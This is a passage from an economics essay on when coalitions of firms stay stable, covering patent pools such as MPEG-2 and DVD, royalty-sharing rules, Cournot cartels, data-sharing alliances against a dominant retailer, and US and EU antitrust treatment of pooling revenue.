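With Thomson outside, the other nine firms would earn more in the model as two pools than as one, because Thomson would charge less if it faced two other licensors. Their total earnings would be 0.111 as a single pool, 0.125 as two pools (0.063 each) and 0.120 as three. This might explain why the nine split into two groups, but the match could be a coincidence, since Aoki and Nagaoka attribute the split to a disagreement over how to divide the royalties.

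The two cases give conflicting evidence about how the other players respond when one refuses to cooperate. The MPEG-2 members stayed together, as under the delta assumption. The DVD companies split up, but into two groups rather than the nine separate firms that the gamma assumption would require.

A broader sample suggests that partial cooperation is common. *To join or not to join* (Layne-Farrar and Lerner, 2011) studied pools built around technical standards. Firms that help develop a standard usually have to declare which of their patents are essential to it, so Layne-Farrar and Lerner could compare the patents in each pool with all those eligible. As Mattioli reports, they estimated that the most complete pool contained 89% of the relevant patents and the least complete only 10%. Most pools included about a third of the eligible firms.

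So patent holders do not generally abandon a pool because others stay out. This counts against gamma as a description of patent pools, but firms sometimes declare patents essential that turn out not to be, which makes pools look less complete than they are. The figures also cover patent holders who never joined, whereas the core concerns what happens after members leave an agreement that includes everyone.

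The evidence is weaker still for competing firms. Members of the MPEG-2 patent pool had reasons to stay together that were unrelated to punishing IBM or Lucent. Firms that lose customers to a departing group might have an even stronger reason to unite, but the patent pools provide no test of this.

### How much can an outsider gain?

In the model, an outsider with a single essential patent earns as much as a pool that owns all the others, because a manufacturer needs licences from both. Mattioli argues that actual outsiders have less power than this. Mattioli collected well-known cases from press reports, court documents and archives, interviewed lawyers and executives who had been directly involved, and examined the MPEG-2 and DVD pools in detail.

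Pools publish their royalty rates, which gives manufacturers an idea of what related patents are worth. An outsider that asks for much more per patent than the pool does therefore has a harder time justifying its price. Staying out is also risky for the patent owner. Aoki and Nagaoka noted that manufacturers also resist high prices because they pay nothing extra when a new member joins the MPEG-2 pool, but do pay extra if the same firm licenses its patents separately.

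Mattioli's interviews reveal constraints that the model omits, but they cover notable disputes rather than a representative sample of pools. The DVD royalties also suggest that outsiders can do well if they act as a group. The 3C firms owned about 42% of the two pools' patents, but they charged $5 per player while 6C charged $4, so they received 56% of the combined royalties on each player. The model predicts 50%, which is closer to that than 3C's share of the patents is.

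The 2018 study also found signs that more patent owners were staying out, and one interviewee said it was getting harder for pools to attract them.

### Do royalty rules keep members in?

Aoki and Nagaoka point out that dividing royalties by the number of patents, though simple, can lead firms to leave a patent pool. In their model, a firm that leaves a complete pool earns 1/9 if everyone else stays together. The complete pool earns 1/4, so a member that owns less than 4/9 of the patents (about 44%) would earn more by leaving.

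The 3C firms fell below this threshold. With 42% of the patents, they would have received at most 0.105 in a single pool, compared with 0.111 if they left and the others stayed together. But if Thomson and 6C also split from each other, the 3C firms would have earned only 0.063 outside, so they would have done better to stay as long as they received at least a quarter of the pool's revenue. Whether the same rule keeps them in the pool therefore depends on how they expect the others to respond.

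A different rule might not have solved the problem. If 3C, 6C and Thomson each expected the other two to stay together, they would be in the same position as the three-firm Cournot cartel, whose delta-core is empty. The companies may have disagreed about the rule because no rule could give each of them what it expected to earn outside.

Mattioli shows that a fixed formula can also make it expensive to bring an outsider back. A pool that pays the same amount for every patent can't raise one member's pay without raising everyone's. If 3C had joined 6C, contributed 42% of the combined patents and still wanted its $5 per player, the pool would have had to charge about $11.90 and give $6.90 to 6C. Manufacturers were paying the two pools a total of $9, so a single licence would have been worthwhile for them only if it saved at least $2.90 per player in other costs. Mattioli concludes that manufacturers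 are sometimes better off with an incomplete pool.

This conclusion holds only if the formula stays in place. A combined pool could have charged the same $9 and paid 3C its $5 and 6C its $4 under a contract that ignored the number of patents. If Aoki and Nagaoka's model is right, the pool could have earned more by charging less.

The W-CDMA pool used a similar formula. It set a royalty of 0.1% for each essential patent, up to a total of 5%, so 50 patents would reach the maximum. Patents beyond the first 50 would reduce the amount paid for each one. More than 30 firms had declared over 950 groups of related patents, about half of them belonging to Qualcomm.

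Aoki and Nagaoka suggest that Qualcomm might have stayed out because a simple count undervalued its most important patents. In their model, the count alone does not explain the decision, because a firm with half the patents would receive 0.125 in a complete pool and at most 0.111 outside. They also mention that some firms owned important patents on a rival standard, and that a company that mainly sells licences has more to gain by staying out. One case cannot show which of these reasons mattered most.

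Their explanation for companies that mainly sell licences is that such a company can earn more as the only outsider to a patent pool than a manufacturer can. Suppose four manufacturers and one research firm all hold essential patents, and each manufacturer sells in a separate market. If the research firm is the only outsider, it collects royalties from all four manufacturers and earns 0.50. A manufacturer in the same position can collect from only the other three, and earns 0.44 including the profit on its own products.

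Layne-Farrar and Lerner's data support this prediction. Firms that both owned patents and made products were more likely to join a pool. Among firms that joined, those whose patents were of similar value were more likely to accept a division based on the number of patents. Mattioli reports that Layne-Farrar and Lerner also found firms were less likely to seek membership if a pool's rule would underpay them.

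Sharing rules therefore seem to influence who joins, and a uniform rule works best among similar firms. However, firms choose which pools to join, and a pool's founders choose its rule. The 3C firms, for example, avoided a formula that would have underpaid them and adopted another. A pool that divides royalties by patent count may be stable because it attracted firms that the rule suited, so its stability doesn't show that imposing the same rule on a more varied group would keep that group together.

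Patent pools show how firms respond when a rule applies only to those who accept it. Unlike departing firms in the equal-division theorem, the 3C pool was free to divide its royalties differently.

### Harm among competitors

Patents on alternative ways of doing the same thing, known as substitutes, are closer to the case of competing firms. If two companies own substitute patents, a pool can raise licence prices by ending competition between them. Either company could then profit by selling its own licence for less.

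*Patent Pool Literature Review* includes abstracts of research by Josh Lerner, Marcin Strojwas and Jean Tirole, who found that pools of substitute patents rarely allow members to license independently. Their later study of 63 pools found that pools of complementary patents, which manufacturers need to use together, were more likely to allow it. Competitors in a pool therefore appear to rely on contracts to stop each other from undercutting it. The research does not show whether pools of substitutes would collapse without those contracts. An outsider with another substitute would usually benefit from the pool's higher prices, so the externality is still positive.

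Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured harm to competitors more directly. When a company invests in research, other firms may learn from it, but it may also take customers from its rivals. The paper uses data on US firms over time to separate these two effects, which is possible because two firms can use similar technology without competing for the same customers, or the reverse.

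Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives to identify the effect of a company's research on other firms. Tax changes lead companies to spend more or less on research for reasons other than their rivals' success, which makes it easier to tell cause from coincidence. The study found that other firms gained much more from the new knowledge than rivals lost in business. The gross return to society was at least twice the return to the companies that paid for the research.

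This is evidence that a firm's innovation can help others on balance even when it hurts competitors. But the study measured research by individual firms, not coalitions, and the benefits came from knowledge that spread beyond the firm that produced it. Firms that pool data can keep it from outsiders. A rival may learn a little from the improved product, but it loses customers without gaining the data behind the improvement. The large average benefit from research is therefore weak evidence that a private data pool would help outsiders.

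Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller firms produced lower returns for society because these firms tended to work in technological niches, where fewer others could use what they learned. The balance between helping other firms and taking their customers therefore varies between groups of firms, so one cannot infer the sign of the externality in a particular market from an average across the economy.

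## Whether a stable outcome is a good one

Core stability depends only on players who could form a group and leave. Customers usually can't, so an agreement may be stable and still be bad for them. The three totals to consider are what a coalition's members earn, what all the players earn, and what customers or the public gain.

These can conflict in the three-firm Cournot market, where the price is 1 minus total output. Customers' surplus is the most they would have paid minus what they actually pay.

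| Grouping | Price | Firms' total profit | Customers' surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| One pair, one outsider | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| All three together | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The firms earn the most as a single cartel, which is stable if a firm that leaves expects the other two to separate. But the cartel doubles the price, and customers lose more than the firms gain. Customers would be better off if the core were empty and the cartel fell apart.

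Customers can also benefit from stability, as they would from a complete patent pool in Aoki and Nagaoka's model.

### When every merger pays but the total falls

Even if we ignore customers, the grand coalition may not be the best outcome for the players. Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, pointed out that it can be inefficient, meaning that some other grouping would give all the players a higher total, even when coalitions always gain by merging. Here is an example with three identical firms:

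| Grouping | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 4 each | 12 |
| One pair, one outsider | pair 9, outsider 1 | 10 |
| All three together | 11 | 11 |

Two firms together earn 9 instead of 8 if they merge. If the third firm then joins them, the three together earn 11 instead of 10. But the first merger cost the third firm 3, so the three firms end up with 11, less than the 12 they earned at the start.

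The core is empty here, because each pair could earn 9 and the grand coalition would need at least 13.5 to satisfy all three pairs. Dividing gains equally makes the pair stable. Each member earns 4.5 and the outsider earns 1, and neither member would earn more by pairing with the outsider or by joining a grand coalition that paid each firm 3.67. The sharing rule therefore stabilises the grouping with the lowest total earnings.

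With three players and side payments, a non-empty core rules out this kind of inefficiency if each pair earns at least as much by merging as its members would when all three players are separate. The three pairs' worths then add up to at least twice the separate players' total earnings, because each player belongs to two pairs. A core-stable division requires the grand coalition to earn at least half of the pairs' combined worth, so it earns at least as much as the separate players do in total.

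This protection disappears with four players:

| Grouping | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 4 each | 16 |
| One pair, two separate | pair 9, the others 1 each | 11 |
| Two pairs | 3 per pair | 6 |
| Three together, one outsider | three 11, outsider 1 | 12 |
| All four together | 15 | 15 |

Every merger again benefits the players who merge. If the four split 15 equally, each gets 3.75. Three players who left would together earn 11 instead of 11.25, and a pair that expected the other two to unite would together earn 3 instead of 7.5. The agreement is core-stable under worst-case expectations, although all four players would be better off if they all stayed separate. They can't dissolve the coalition and stay apart, because any two would then gain by forming a pair.

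They could solve the problem with a binding promise not to cooperate. The grand coalition would then earn at least 16, because its members could agree to act as they would have separately. For this reason, theorists often assume that the grand coalition is efficient. The assumption fails when acting together has its own drawbacks, for instance because a large group is hard to manage or the law forbids some joint decisions.

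Alonso-Meijide and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether merging is worthwhile. The merged coalition must earn at least the sum of what its parts could earn under different groupings of the other players, even if those groupings could not occur together. In the three-firm example, a pair can earn 9, and the third firm can earn 4 if the other two are separate. The grand coalition would therefore have to earn at least 13 to pass, but it earns less. In any game that passes, the grand coalition is efficient. Hafalir's convexity condition also guarantees this.

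Hafalir also designed a procedure that leads players to the most efficient grouping in any game of this kind. Ordinary bargaining is less reliable. In Montero's model, players reach agreement without delay if any set of coalitions would profit from merging, but the resulting grouping may still be inefficient. Choosing the proposer at random tends to favour the proposer, while a fixed order tends to favour those who respond. Neither procedure is always more efficient.

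### Too few coalitions or too many

Huang and Sjöström's recursive core, in which departing players expect the others to respond in their own interest, can also select an inefficient grouping. That grouping may combine players who would do better in separate coalitions, or keep apart players who should work together.

Suppose firms A and B could repair a security flaw in software that they and firm C all use. The work would cost A and B 10 more than it saved them, but it would save C 30, so the three firms would gain 20 in total if A and B did it as a pair. But A and B won't do it unless C pays them, which C can do only by joining their coalition.

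If running a three-firm coalition costs 8, the three can earn 12 together, and nobody can do better by leaving. They form the grand coalition, but this stable grouping has too few coalitions, because the total would be higher with C outside. If running it costs 25, the three would lose 5 together, so nobody cooperates and the flaw remains. The stable grouping then has too many coalitions.

The inefficiency would disappear if C could pay for the repair through a simple contract, without a joint organisation. Whether a stable outcome is efficient therefore depends partly on which agreements are cheap and legal. In Yang and Kandasamy's example of four firms swapping data, the exchange that passed their stability test left every firm worse off than no exchange.

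### What customers lose in the data market

In Tang and colleagues' market, the firms' combined market share is always 100%, however they share data, but the way they share it can affect how accurate a prediction each customer receives.

With six identical firms, linear weights and equal division within each coalition, the stable outcome is a coalition of four and a coalition of two. Under full exchange, each firm would receive data from five others, so every customer would get a prediction with an accuracy of 5. In the stable outcome, the four firms have an accuracy of 3 and serve 12/14 of the market. The other two have an accuracy of 1 and serve the remaining 2/14. Weighting each firm's accuracy by its market share gives the average that customers receive:

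(12/14) × 3 + (2/14) × 1 = 38/14 ≈ 2.7

Customers therefore get 46% less accuracy than under full exchange. The four firms in the larger coalition together gain the 19 percentage points of market share that the other two lose. Firms as a whole lose nothing, so customers bear the entire loss.

The loss is somewhat smaller in larger markets. Twelve firms form coalitions of eight and four, which gives an average accuracy of 6.3 instead of 11, or 43% less. As the number of firms grows, the loss approaches 35%. The loss is also smaller if extra accuracy matters less to customers who already have good predictions. For example, if customers' benefit rises with the square root of accuracy, the loss in the six-firm market is 27%.

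Full exchange may be the wrong comparison, because it is not stable either. The unequal deal described earlier, in which A and B receive much more data than their partners, gives customers an average accuracy of only 2.2. If firms would otherwise make deals like that one, the stable split is better for customers.

Equal division is also better than no sharing. For this comparison, suppose a firm's own data count as much as a rival's. The firms still split into four and two, but customers now get an average accuracy of 3.6, compared with 1 if nobody shares and 6 under full exchange, so equal division achieves about half of the possible improvement.

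Average accuracy is an imperfect measure of customers' welfare, because some customers choose a less accurate firm for its brand or convenience. In models where market shares are proportional to weights, economists usually measure welfare by the logarithm of the total weight, which accounts for such preferences. In the original six-firm example, the total weight falls from 30 under full exchange to 14 in the stable outcome, so customers are still worse off by this measure.

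Neither measure includes prices, because the model has none. This omission matters most for the rule that makes the outcome stable.

### When dividing revenue creates a cartel

Suppose that the three Cournot firms agree to divide their revenue equally, but each still chooses its own output. If *Q* is total output, each firm receives:

*Q*(1 − *Q*)/3

The pooled revenue is largest when *Q* is 1/2, the output of a monopoly. Each firm will therefore hold back production until the price doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, even if the firms never discuss prices. A firm no longer gains by cutting its price to take a customer from a partner, because the revenue goes into the same pool.

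Equal division also weakens competition with outsiders. If one of four members spends 10 on an improvement that wins 30 in revenue from firms outside the coalition, it keeps only 7.5 of that revenue, so it loses money on the improvement unless its partners share the cost.

US courts have ruled against arrangements of this type. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), two newspapers in Tucson had kept separate newsrooms but set prices jointly and pooled their profits. The Supreme Court held that the arrangement violated the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. In 1970 Congress created a limited exemption for newspapers, which other competitors who pool revenue cannot use.

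US courts are usually more lenient towards exchanges of information, which they judge by their likely effect on competition. However, businesses have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the federal antitrust agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. According to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, the agencies did not replace them and encouraged businesses to consult the statutes and case law.

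In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into possible new guidance on topics including data sharing and algorithmic pricing. *In a Once in a Generation Opportunity* (2026), a note by the law firm Cadwalader, gives April 24, 2026 as the deadline for comments.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows an exception if an agreement meets four conditions:

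- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply these rules to data sharing. They treat exchanges of future prices as especially serious. They also note that an exclusive data exchange can put firms outside it at a significant disadvantage, as happens to the two firms in the smaller coalition.

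Firms might use the equal-division theorem to argue that pooling revenue is indispensable because their data exchange would break down without it. That argument is weak for identical firms, which would earn the same amount if they had the same data. If coalition members had to share all their data with one another, the same coalitions of four and two would form without pooling revenue. The argument is stronger for firms with different brands or prediction methods, which would earn unequal amounts from the same data. But they would still have to show that customers gain more from better predictions than they lose from weaker price competition.

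### Small firms against a dominant one

Defenders of data alliances can reply that some alliances increase competition by helping small firms challenge a much larger one. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz examine when small retailers would want to share data for this purpose.

Their basic example has two retailers, A and B, and two products, X and Y. Two yes-or-no facts determine which product a customer wants, but A knows only the first fact and B only the second. Suppose there are 100 customers:

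| First fact | Second fact | Customers | Product they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 56 | X |
| No | Yes | 20 | Y |
| Yes | No | 20 | Y |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | X |

Each retailer does best to offer X when it sees a "no" and Y when it sees a "yes". Both are then right about the 56 customers in the first row, only one is right about each of the next 40, and both are wrong about the last 4. A customer buys only if a retailer offers the right product, and chooses at random if more than one does.

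The next table shows sales with and without a giant competitor that knows both facts about everyone. The retailers can share data selectively through a trusted intermediary.

| Data the retailers share | Sales of each retailer without the giant | Sales of each retailer against the giant | Giant's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 28.7 | 42.7 |
| Only about the 4 customers neither can predict | 50 | 30 | 40 |
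| Everything | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Without the giant, the retailers gain only by serving the 4 customers they would otherwise have missed. Against the giant, they also gain by helping each other with customers that one of them could already predict. If only B offers such a customer the right product, B wins the sale from the giant half the time. If A offers it too, the retailers together win two thirds of the time. B loses some sales this way but makes up for them with A's data about other customers.

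This exchange works because A and B have equally valuable data. Suppose instead that the four groups contain 63, 30, 5 and 2 customers. Against the giant, B sells 36 without sharing but would sell only 33.3 if both retailers shared everything, so it would refuse. The intermediary could give all the data to both retailers half the time and only to B the other half. B would then still sell 36, while A's sales would rise from 23.5 to 28.

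Gradwohl and Tennenholtz proved that, if the retailers' combined data identify exactly what every customer wants, sharing helps them compete against the giant in any market where it would help them if the giant were absent. This can fail if the combined data leave some doubt. The retailers might then do best as a pair by offering a customer different products, so that one product is sure to be what the customer wants, but each may prefer to offer the product the customer is more likely to want.

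These results are about the retailers' profits. The giant already offers every customer the right product, so in this model the alliance only moves sales from one seller to another. Any benefit to customers must come from something the model leaves out, such as lower prices or the survival of smaller retailers. The paper also does not cover antitrust law.

Tang and colleagues' model of market shares further supports the reply. Suppose a giant has a weight of 6 and three small firms have a weight of 1 each, based on their own data. If the small firms pool all their data, each has a weight of 3, and the giant's market share falls from 67% to 40%. The average accuracy customers receive falls slightly, from 4.3 to 4.2, because some of them switch to firms that are still less accurate than the giant. But the total weight rises from 9 to 15, so by the usual measure customers are better off. No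 firm's predictions have become worse, and the customers who switch do so by choice.

Customers would gain even more if the giant shared its data too. All four firms would then have a weight of 9, for a total of 36. The giant would refuse, since its market share would fall to 25%, but the small firms don't need its consent to form their own alliance.
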